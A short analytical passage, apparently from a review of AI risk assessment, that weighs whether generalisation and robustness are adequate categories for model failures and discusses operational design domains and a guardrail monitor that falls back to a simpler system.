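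The argument for replacing the names of the two causes is that they assume a narrow task. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the safety standards rely on engineers being able to list the ways a component can fail, and that the best end-to-end systems are the least suited to this. Cercola and colleagues give three explanations that lead to different remedies, but all three could result from the same gap in the training data. "Insufficient generalisation" would correctly describe each case, but developers could not tell from it which part to repair. The names also describe only errors, so they do not cover GPT-5's correct answers without the image, which are a warning sign that an error rate would not show.

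These objections support adding categories more than abandoning the existing ones. Generalisation and robustness describe the inputs on which a model fails, while Cercola and colleagues describe where in the model the failure arises, and engineers need both. Above all, pretrained models lack a stated task, and without one "insufficient" has no meaning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* therefore proposes defining an ODD for each application instead of trying to evaluate a general model for every conceivable use. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes enforcing such limits with a monitor that switches to a simpler, well-understood system when the model goes outside them. This is easier for a robot, which can stop, than for a medical chatbot, where refusing to answer may also harm the patient.
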